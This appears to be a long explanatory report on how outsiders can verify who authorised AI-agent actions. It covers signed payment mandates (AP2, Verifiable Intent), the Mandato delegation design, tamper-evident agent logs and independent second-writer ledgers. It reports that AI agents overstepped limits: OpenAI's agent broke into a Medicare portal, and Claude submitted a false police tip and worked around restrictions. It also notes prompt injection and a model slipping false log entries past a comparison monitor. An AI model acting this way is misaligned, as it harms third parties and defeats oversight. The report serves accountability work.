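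The user approves the mandate on what AP2 calls a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app. The agent drafts the text, the screen displays it, and the user confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. Only ordinary, predictable code may run this screen, never a language model, because an attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads (prompt injection). AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent such attacks, and requires developers to treat every agent as a possible attacker.

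In the protocol's "human present" mode, the user sees the final basket and approves it. In "human not present" mode, the user signs open mandates and leaves. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so no other agent can use them. A shop that doubts whether a purchase meets the open mandates' conditions can ask the user to return to approve it, as AP2's *Flow Examples* explains.

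An agent could try to use one open mandate to buy shoes from two shops. The rules forbid a second attempt until the agent has received a signed rejection of the first. Payment companies may also refuse duplicates, but the specification does not require them to.

### Whose key signs for the user

A mandate can carry the user's approval without the user's own signature. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, part of a companion standard for online orders, allows two arrangements. In one, a digital wallet signs with the key tied to the user's credential from a bank or card network. In the other, the company that runs the shopping platform signs with its own key after the user consents, and the shop "trusts the platform's signature implies user consent".

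The second arrangement provides only second-hand evidence of the user's consent. The signature proves that the company vouched for that consent, but an outside observer still has to decide whether to believe the company. AP2 also lets one company fill several roles, so the firm whose agent made the purchase may also have run the screen and signed for the user. An arbiter should find out early which arrangement applied.

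### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent with Google on 5 March 2026. It is compatible with AP2 and describes in more detail how a shop can trace an agent's purchase back to a cardholder. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) sets out three layers of signed credentials.

| Layer | Who signs | What the signature covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank or other credential provider | The link between a cardholder and the key on the cardholder's device | About a year |
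| 2 | The user's device | A final purchase, or conditions for a later one | About 15 minutes for a final purchase, 24 hours to 30 days for conditions |
| 3 | The agent | The purchase it made under those conditions | About 5 minutes |

Each layer specifies the key that may sign the next one. A shop can therefore trace the agent's signature back to the key the user signed with to approve the agent, and then to the bank that vouched for the user. If the user approves the final purchase in person, the third layer is unnecessary.

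The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that maintains the standards behind passkeys, says the user has to complete a biometric check based on the same family of standards before an agent can buy anything. A passkey is a secret key that replaces a password. The owner unlocks it on a phone or computer with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, and the website receives only a signature, so a fake website cannot collect the key as it could a password. Passkeys would make it harder for a duty officer to log in as Colonel X, though not impossible if the colonel had told him the PIN.

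Both systems use selective disclosure, which lets the user sign a whole statement and show each party only part of it. A Merkle tree would similarly let a state reveal only part of a strike record, but in these systems the user signs the separate hashes.

Verifiable Intent's specification states some large limits. Software can enforce conditions on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but a product's name, brand, colour and size are for information only. The specification does not cover how companies issue and manage keys, how a bank enrols its customers, or how to resolve a dispute, which are some of the first things an arbiter would ask about.

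### What is in use and what is still a draft

People already let agents shop for them. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live purchases by agents in July 2026, and that shopping was the most common use of Muse, Meta's personal agent, with an average purchase of over $200. But a purchase by an agent does not show that anyone signed a mandate for it.

Signed mandates are still at an early stage. The website analysis company Lumar (2026) found named early adopters of AP2 by late July, but no verified use outside trials. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) announced that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into its agent payment service within months. The Verifiable Intent specification was still at version 0.1 that spring.

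Google and Mastercard have given their work to the FIDO Alliance as a starting point for common standards. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group writing the payment standard, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group on how users delegate actions to agents. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has separately published a draft framework and asked for comments.

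AP2's documents are still inconsistent in places. UCP notes that two of them differ on which types of signature are acceptable. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. If a shop and a bank read such a number in different units, their limits would differ by a factor of 100.

### A $180 pair of running shoes

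Suppose Nora tells her agent on Tuesday to buy running shoes for up to $200 from Shop A or Shop B by Friday. AP2 identifies permitted goods by item number, so the agent has to turn "running shoes" into a list of specific items. It picks four models in her size and drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair from the list, from either shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200 to either shop, until the end of Friday. Nora reads both on the trusted screen and approves them with her fingerprint, and her phone signs them with its key.

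On Wednesday Shop A cuts the price of one shoe model to $180. The shop signs a basket containing a pair, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The bank that issued Nora's card checks the payment mandates and releases a payment code that works only for this purchase. The shop checks the checkout mandates, takes the payment and ships the shoes. The shop and its payment processor each sign a receipt.

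The table shows what each party can check if this goes to plan, and in three cases where something goes wrong.

| Case | Shop A | Card issuer | Later arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchase goes to plan | The mandate names this shop, the shoes are on the list, and the basket is the one it signed | $180 is under $200, the mandate allows this shop, and it is not yet Saturday | Both mandates and both receipts belong to the same purchase |
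| A thief uses Nora's key | The same checks succeed | The same checks succeed, but the order may look unusual for her | Her key signed, but who used it? |
| The screen showed other terms | The same checks succeed | The same checks succeed | The signed text is clear, but Nora may never have seen it |
| Nora gets shoes she did not want | The shoes are on the list | The price is within the limit | The purchase met the signed conditions, but perhaps not her request |

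If nothing goes wrong, the shop does not need to know that Nora was willing to pay up to $200. That limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the bank and the payment processor. A shop that processes its own payments might see it.

The arbiter can establish more than either company alone, but only if the records still exist. Under AP2, the shop or the agent should supply the checkout mandate, but the protocol does not specify how long anyone must keep it. If both had deleted it, the arbiter could confirm that Nora's mandate allowed a $180 payment to Shop A but could not determine which goods she had approved.

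#### The stolen key

A short list of conditions in a mandate limits the damage if a thief steals the agent's key, but not if the thief can sign as the user. With the agent's key and Nora's open mandates, a thief could buy only one of four pairs of shoes, from either of two shops, by Friday. With Nora's own key, the thief could sign new mandates with much higher limits until the bank noticed and withdrew the key.

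To establish who used Nora's key, the arbiter would need evidence from outside the mandates, such as the delivery address, her phone's location, or a record of two failed fingerprint checks before someone entered the PIN.

#### The misleading screen

Suppose a faulty app showed Nora "up to $200 from Shop A or Shop B" while the text her key signed allowed $2,000 from any shop. The signatures and hashes could still check out, but the mandates would be evidence of what the screen should have shown. AP2 goes too far in treating mandates that pass these checks as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

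The ban on language models in the screen's software helps here because ordinary code should display the same mandate the same way each time. An arbiter could load the disputed text into the version of the app that Nora had and see how it appears. This test would expose a design that hid the limit below the bottom of the screen, but not malicious software that had since deleted itself from her phone.

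#### The wrong shoes

Nora may have wanted shoes for road running, but the agent chose a trail-running model and she signed the list without noticing. She now has shoes she can't use, even though the shop and the bank did their jobs and the agent stayed within its mandate.

The details of the mandate affect how often this happens. In AP2's sample, the item number includes the size, so the shop's software can reject the wrong size. If the size appeared only in a description, Verifiable Intent would treat it as informational, and a purchase in the wrong size would go through. If the agent chose the right shoes and the shop sent different ones, the signed basket would be strong evidence for Nora, but she would still have to show what was in the parcel.

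### The intent gap

A signature shows that a key was used to sign a text, but not that a person understood the text or wanted what followed from it. Better cryptography doesn't close this intent gap, because every signature in Nora's case was valid.

The approval screen helps catch an agent's misunderstandings only to the extent that users read it. Suppose that agents misunderstand five requests in every 100, and that users notice three of the five mistakes and refuse to sign. They then sign 97 mandates, of which two are wrong, so a signature raises the chance that the text matches the request from 95% to about 98%. If users approve whatever appears, they sign all 100 mandates and the chance stays at 95%, even though every signature is valid.

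Fortune's article recommends that the agent's provider keep the user's original words as well as the structured version. An arbiter could then compare Nora's request with the list of four models to see who mistakenly added the trail-running shoes. The comparison would not show whether Nora noticed them.

The gap can widen when one agent passes a task to another. A draft circulated through the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists threats to such systems, including "intent drift" and forged requests that lead to action without valid consent. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents.

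Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how to control what agents do. They argue that every important action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Few of the documented deployments they found meet all three requirements reliably. Signed mandates work well for tracing and limiting a purchase but poorly for challenging one, because AP2 and Verifiable Intent both leave dispute procedures to others.

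The same review found that limiting the combined effect of many actions remains a largely unsolved problem. Ten purchases of $200 may each be acceptable while a total of $2,000 is not. AP2 has a budget condition for repeated purchases, but somebody has to keep the running total. If a mandate allowed cards from two banks, each bank might see only the purchases made with its own card.

### Mandates for officials and their agents

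Shopping mandates cover only purchases, but *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes signed mandates for anything an agent does through software tools, such as sending letters or changing records. The design follows the Italian law of delegation, in which one person acts in the name of another. Racioppi maps the design onto EU rules on AI, privacy and electronic signatures.

Mandato sits between the agent and its tools, compares every action with the mandate, and blocks any action the mandate does not cover. For example, a town official might sign a mandate for an agent that handles parking fines. The agent may send reminders by itself, must ask a person before it issues a fine, and may never delete a record. When it proposes a fine, the person sees the proposal next to the relevant clause of the mandate. Mandato records both permissions and refusals in a hash-linked log.

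An agent can pass part of its mandate to another agent, but only on equal or narrower terms. If the first agent may spend $200, it can let the second spend $150 but not $250. An action that needed a person's confirmation still needs it. This prevents powers from growing as a task passes between agents, although the second agent can still misunderstand the task.

Mandato accepts an organisational role or an organisation's seal in place of a person's signature, so a valid mandate may identify only an office rather than a named person. It also lets the signatory approve an action after the software has refused it or sent it for review. That approval may have legal effect, but it is not authorisation in advance. Mandato records the approval as a new log entry and leaves the earlier one unchanged, so the log shows the order of the two events.

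Racioppi is still building Mandato and has published no test results, but plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request. These measurements would be useful evidence about their judgement. Racioppi concedes that an agent can meet every condition and still misuse its powers, because conditions limit "authority, not judgment".

### What a military or government command would also need

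A military command could use much of this scheme. An officer could approve a strike on a trusted screen, and the launcher could be built to fire only with a valid mandate. But an open mandate would have the same problem as Colonel X's "any rocket launcher in the northern sector before dawn". The command would need a rule that certain actions always require a closed mandate, which covers one strike on one target.

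It would also need someone to vouch for the target's description. Shop A signs the basket, so if it describes the goods falsely, its signature is evidence against it. But nobody who knows the target building signs a statement of what is inside. An officer could have signed a valid mandate for the Minab attack that described the school as a naval facility.

Shops and banks check mandates partly because they may lose money if they accept a bad one. In a military command, by contrast, the officer, the launch crew and the record keepers all work for the same side and may all benefit from the same false account. Payment systems can also tolerate a few mistakes in every 100 purchases, because buyers can return items bought by mistake.

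#### A register of keys, people and powers

The largest missing piece is a register that outsiders can trust. Nora's bank confirms that her key belongs to her. In Colonel X's case, an observer would need to know that, at the time, the key was his and he was authorised to approve this kind of strike in this sector.

*How to Count AIs*, a legal proposal, would create a register for a different purpose. AIs would run special companies owned by identifiable humans, and every official act would carry a digital certificate. The certificate would lead to an owner who may never have approved the act. After a missile strike, investigators often know which state owned the missile, so a military register has to record each person's powers.

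Those powers change constantly. Suppose Colonel X hands over to his deputy at 18:00, and an order carries the colonel's signature from 18:20. The signature is valid, but his authority has ended. If the ministry were able to edit the register later, it could make the order look authorised by extending his term to 19:00. To prevent this, it could commit to the register's contents by depositing a hash of the whole register with an outside body every hour. It should do so even when nothing has changed, and include a new random number in the hashed data each time, so that the deposits don't reveal when an officer has died or lost his post.

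#### Disclosing an entry safely

The ministry could not publish the register itself, because an enemy would learn which officers to kill, bribe or blackmail, and how many it had to remove before nobody could approve a strike. States keep their systems for authenticating nuclear launch orders secret for similar reasons.

A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Suppose Nora has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they are different colours. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and chooses whether to swap them. He then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million. After 20 correct answers,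 the friend can be confident that the colours differ, though he still does not know which ball is red.

Software can produce a similar proof in a single step. The prototype in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* lets an agent prove that a request satisfies a policy without revealing some facts about itself. In the full design, the checker sees the agent's public identifier, the policy version, the time, and hashes of the request and its circumstances, but the prototype does not yet include the circumstances. The paper also leaves open the question of link, which is how to prove that the agent carries out the action the proof covered.

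A ministry might use the same method to prove that the key used to sign a strike order belonged to someone listed in that hour's register as having the power to approve such a strike. The proof would not reveal the officer's name to the public. In a criminal case or lawsuit, a court would need the right to open the register entry in private to identify the officer.

Even then, the proof could be relied on only if the register was accurate. It would still succeed if the ministry had invented a colonel or given 40 officers the same key. Somebody outside the ministry would have to check the entries. For instance, a judge with security clearance could choose 20 officers at random each year, meet them, and confirm that each one held the key and knew what it could approve. If one entry in ten was false, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one false entry.

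## Records kept by AI agents and reports from their developers

A signed mandate shows what a user allowed an agent to do. The record of what the agent then did usually comes from the software that ran it, and when an agent misbehaves, the public often hears about it first from the company that built it. Both the record and the company's report come from interested parties.

An outside observer can catch most false entries in an agent's record by comparing it with a record that someone else kept. But the other record seldom covers the moment when a person gives an order or approval, which is the moment that matters most in a dispute about authorisation.

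### Who writes an agent's record

A language model cannot open a file or send an email by itself. A program called a harness passes the model's requests to the right tools, returns the results and writes a record of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who did not witness the run can check such a record.

A language model read the code of sixteen agent frameworks, the packages that people use to run agents, to check whether each kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. The model had to quote a file and line for each verdict, and it found no framework that kept such a record. The best three kept a log that the software itself wrote and could add to but not change, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A second company's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave the remaining framework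 partial credit.

Records can mislead even when nobody means them to. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool request per reply. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single request, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one of the models tested, SWE-agent's records omitted some of the model's requests. The remaining entries were all true, but an investigator could not tell from them that the model had first tried to do something else. Of 365 unaltered records examined, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

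### Why a seal protects a record only after it is written

Software can seal its record with a hash chain. It hashes each new entry together with the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

A hash chain can show that an entry was changed later, but not that it was false when written. Suppose an entry reads "14:05, asked Colonel X for approval", and a clerk later changes it to "14:05, Colonel X approved". An outsider who already holds the latest hash in the chain can detect the change, because the clerk's version will not match it. But if the software itself wrote "Colonel X approved" at 14:05 when he had not, it calculated the hash from the false entry, so the record will still match. The hashes proposed for weapon records have the same weakness.

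Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

### What a careful reader can tell

A close reader might still notice that something is wrong with a record. To measure this, the team had five harnesses carry out fourteen coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. Eight tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from a standard collection of software bugs. Three AI models and a group of human volunteers then read records of the runs and tried to work out which fault the agent had been fixing and whether anyone had altered the record. Each altered copy had one entry removed, invented or rewritten, for example so that a failed test appeared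 to have passed.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered copies altered | Called clean originals altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, since models that saw only the finished code named the fault in at most 17% of runs. But the models that read the records were poor at detecting changes to them. Gemini caught the most altered copies, largely because it tended to flag copies whether or not they had been altered. Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered copies from unaltered ones, but it missed half of the altered ones.

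Sonnet 5's result is therefore much stronger evidence when it flags a record as altered than when it finds nothing wrong. If an observer starts with a 50% probability that a record is false, a flag from Sonnet 5 raises that to about 91% (a likelihood ratio of 49/5, or about 10). If Sonnet 5 finds nothing wrong, the probability falls only to about 35% (a ratio of 51/95). If the human panel finds nothing wrong, it falls only to about 41%.

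Omissions were even harder to detect. When asked whether a record was faithful, Sonnet 5 expressed doubt about 7 of the 14 records from which aider had dropped a reply, but also about 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek expressed doubt about more of the faithful records than the incomplete ones.

The models also judged their own evidence poorly. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label those supported by more than the agent's own words. A fixed rule then checked who had written each passage. Sonnet 5 overstated the share of passages with such support by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. If an investigator asks a model whether the log confirms that Colonel X approved a strike, the model could easily present the agent's own claim as confirmation.

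### What a second writer adds

A second writer is a party outside the acting system that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed one at the two points that a harness cannot avoid. It logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started, and every file the harness changed. The harness could not write to this record.

A simple program then compared the two accounts. A message that appeared only in the ledger meant the harness had left something out, and one that appeared only in the record meant the harness had invented or changed something. The comparison exposed every falsehood in aider's 28 false records, where the hash chain had found nothing.

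In the strictest test, the team fixed all the rules before making any of the records. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported missing entries in 15 of the 84, but those reports were correct because SWE-agent had dropped the requests. With only 84 clean records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but at first it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because of one harmless behaviour of the harnesses. After the team added exemptions for such behaviours, it flagged one clean record. An auditor who meets an unfamiliar kind of record should probably expect to make similar adjustments.

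The team also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip false entries past the comparison. All 65 of its attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 of its attempts to reuse a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. The team then changed the rules so that each ledger entry could be matched to only one entry in the record, and all 50 of the model's attempts after that failed. The change would matter a great deal for approvals, because genuine approvals look much alike and the obvious fraud would be to copy Tuesday's approval into Wednesday's record.

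The ledger was also useful because it recorded actions as well as messages. In 14 runs, the harness was modified to report failing tests to the model as passed, so any false results also entered the message log. The action records included the code that each test program returned when it finished, which exposed the false results in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

A second writer helps only if it is independent, because whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. The team checked its ledger against the model provider's copies, and all 708 calls matched exactly. An outsider cannot make this check when one company both supplies the model and runs the agent.

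The comparison software needed only about 230 lines of standard code, plus a short set of rules for each type of record. The lack of second writers among the sixteen frameworks therefore has little to do with technical difficulty.

### Approvals that nobody gave

*Hearsay* did not test human approvals. Three of its five harnesses can ask the user to confirm an action, but the team ran them "with every confirmation pre-answered", so any approval was only nominal. An investigator who found the same setting in a disputed run would know that nobody had approved any individual action, even if the log contained confirmations.

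The comparison also does not cover the prompts that a harness writes, because no second party witnesses them. One of the false entries it missed was in a user's prompt, where an order from a person would normally appear. To cover approvals, a second party would have to record the person's confirmation where it is given, for instance on a separate device with its own log. In Zhao's example of the company email, the permission server did this.

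The share of requests that a user approves does not alone show whether the user exercised judgement. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and the user approves 98%. A perfect reviewer would refuse exactly the 20 harmful requests. Someone who refused 20 at random would have the same approval rate but would stop, on average, fewer than one harmful request. An observer therefore needs to know which requests the user refused.

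A developer could check whether users consider requests before approving them by planting test requests that any attentive user should refuse, such as permission to delete a file the user has just asked to keep, with the deletion disabled. If users approved 90 of 100 such requests, their ordinary approvals would be weak evidence that they had thought about what they were approving.

### The OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

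In June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI says that no person directed the agent to do this, which is the opposite of the position officials took over Minab.

The site publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, the agent's test was to find figures on Australian spending on medicines. The agent obtained public and non-public data. Neither side has found evidence that it accessed patient records.

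Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives more dates, taken from The Guardian.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, Australian time | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing old test runs |
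| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, reads the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells Australia's signals intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by now, nine days after the email |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
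| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly calls the incident a "hack" |

The government therefore learned of the breach from the company responsible for it, 84 days late. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that it had learned to report partial information sooner. The agency was also slow to respond. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency first asked for details eleven days after reading it.

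The Australian government and OpenAI seemed at first to disagree about what the agent had done. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that Prime Minister Albanese said the agent had written files to a government server, and that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. But OpenAI had told the agency in an email of 10 September, made public later, that the model created and read back "a small test file on the server". An observer who compared only the public statements would have thought this point was disputed when both sides already accepted it.

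### How an outsider could check that nobody gave an order

OpenAI has described the lack of permission in two ways. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) because its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". A week later, OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that the models had done so "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

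The first statement needs no evidence from inside OpenAI, because only the Australian government could permit access to its non-public data. The access would have been unauthorised even if an OpenAI employee had ordered it. The second statement is a factual claim about what people at OpenAI did that an outsider would have to check.

The best place to start is the complete record of the run, including the task, the settings and every message sent to the agent while it worked. Services Australia could have asked for a hash of that record on the day it read the email, which would have revealed any later changes made while OpenAI finished its review. OpenAI would still have had almost three months before that day to alter the record.

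The portal's own logs are a second record, which OpenAI did not write. Investigators could check each record for entries missing from the other, as in *Hearsay*. If a request reached the portal but was missing from OpenAI's record, that record would be incomplete. If everything matched, OpenAI's account of the agent's actions would deserve much more trust. But the logs on the server in Canberra would not include any instructions that somebody typed in San Francisco. No outside provider holds a copy of those instructions either, because OpenAI both made the model and ran the agent.

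Re-running the test would provide evidence that does not depend on old logs. Investigators could give the same model the same task 1,000 times on an isolated copy of the portal. If the model broke in 12 times without being told to, the original break-in could have happened without an order. If it never broke in, they would have more reason to look for a missing message or a different setting. They would need OpenAI's help to obtain the model, and some assurance that it had not changed since June.

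They could also question the people who wrote the task and those who could send the agent messages that night. Under Zhao's rule for missing approvals, the lack of an order in the log would be evidence that none was given only if the log was complete for the whole run.

Kwon's claim is nevertheless probably true. A request for spending figures would be a poor cover for an attack on a statistics website, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents where its agents did things their users had not intended. There is also independent evidence that models can behave this way. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a model made by Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and reported that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. But OpenAI has a strong interest in the claim being believed, because the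 Australian government is considering whether the breach broke the law, and a deliberate order would look much worse than an accident.

Even if nobody ordered the break-in, somebody decided to let an agent without the usual safeguards work on the open internet. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should check an agent's authority each time it uses a tool, instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. The log would then contain a decision about each request to the portal. Without those checks, the closest to a named authoriser is whoever approved the test, and that person approved a class of actions whose limits nobody had defined.

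### Anthropic's disclosures in October

On 9 October Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, sometimes by working around restrictions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations affected, partly at their request, but says that Anthropic notified each US government agency involved and briefed the White House.

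Withholding the names protects organisations whose systems may still have weaknesses, but journalists and researchers then do not know whom to ask for a second record. An outsider can check an unnamed case only if the victim comes forward, as the Philadelphia police did.

On 18 July a Claude model submitted an invented sighting through the police department's form for tips on unsolved murders. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police then found the submission in their own records and the notification email in a spam folder. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had told them as soon as it completed its technical review, though it had stopped the test on the day it found the tip.

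Anthropic took 72 days to find what it later passed on, compared with OpenAI's 54, and then nine days to pass it on, compared with OpenAI's 30. The police also had an exact copy of what the model had sent, which most victims lack. The copy confirmed that the tip existed and when it arrived but, like the Medicare portal's logs, could not show what anyone had told the model to do.

By Anthropic's account, staff had directed Claude to random websites to complete tasks there and had forbidden it to log in, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". Staff did not order a false tip or clearly rule one out. Whether the submission went beyond what they had approved depends on the meaning of "destructive", which two people could honestly interpret differently. A related test is easier to judge because Claude sometimes submitted forms after Anthropic had told it to fill them in and stop before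 the last step.

The reliability of a developer's claim to have found every incident depends on how thorough its search was. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

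An Anthropic manager told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no similar cases there, "and we have looked". The search gave this answer some weight, but an outsider could hardly repeat it. OpenAI's equivalent review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. At both companies AI models do much of the reading, and *Hearsay* suggests that they will often miss what a record leaves out.

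An outside tester is in a better position when it instructs the model itself, as AISI did. AISI knew first-hand what the model had been told to do, while Anthropic was an outsider on that question. AISI published its findings on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, so the test itself had human approval even though the model's actions did not.

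### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to people who work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions.

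OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Under these terms, the companies keep much of the control over evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the report that METR published on 5 November, after more than eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR reached its own estimate and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but said that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore could not check how METR had reached its estimate.

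Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed these ties and that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. The point about staffing is hard to dispute, because METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, or roughly 1,100 working hours, and the company had just searched 481 million transcripts.

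Gyges's objections matter most for a broad judgement, such as whether a company is behaving safely. A question about authorisation can be much narrower, such as whether a record shows that a particular person approved a run before it started. A few assessors could answer that in a day, and METR would risk its reputation by answering falsely. Preparing for an outside reader can also help the company find its own mistakes. When it was gathering material for METR, Anthropic noticed the transcripts that its first scan had missed.

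Assessors' access to approval records depends on terms that differ between Anthropic and OpenAI. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes METR's access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. If that team can look up who approved a test, METR probably can too. At OpenAI, assessors could see such records only if the agreed scope included them.

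An outside assessor who found the record of an approval could still inform the public if the approver's name were redacted. For example, METR might write that a manager with the authority to approve a test did so at 14:10, four hours before it began, while Anthropic removed the manager's name. The public would then have an independent account of the manager's authority and the time of approval, and a court could later ask for the name. The assessor would still need to find out whether the manager had read the plan.

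This kind of access covers what a company does on its own systems. It does not extend to a military customer's classified network, so it would probably not have helped with Minab.
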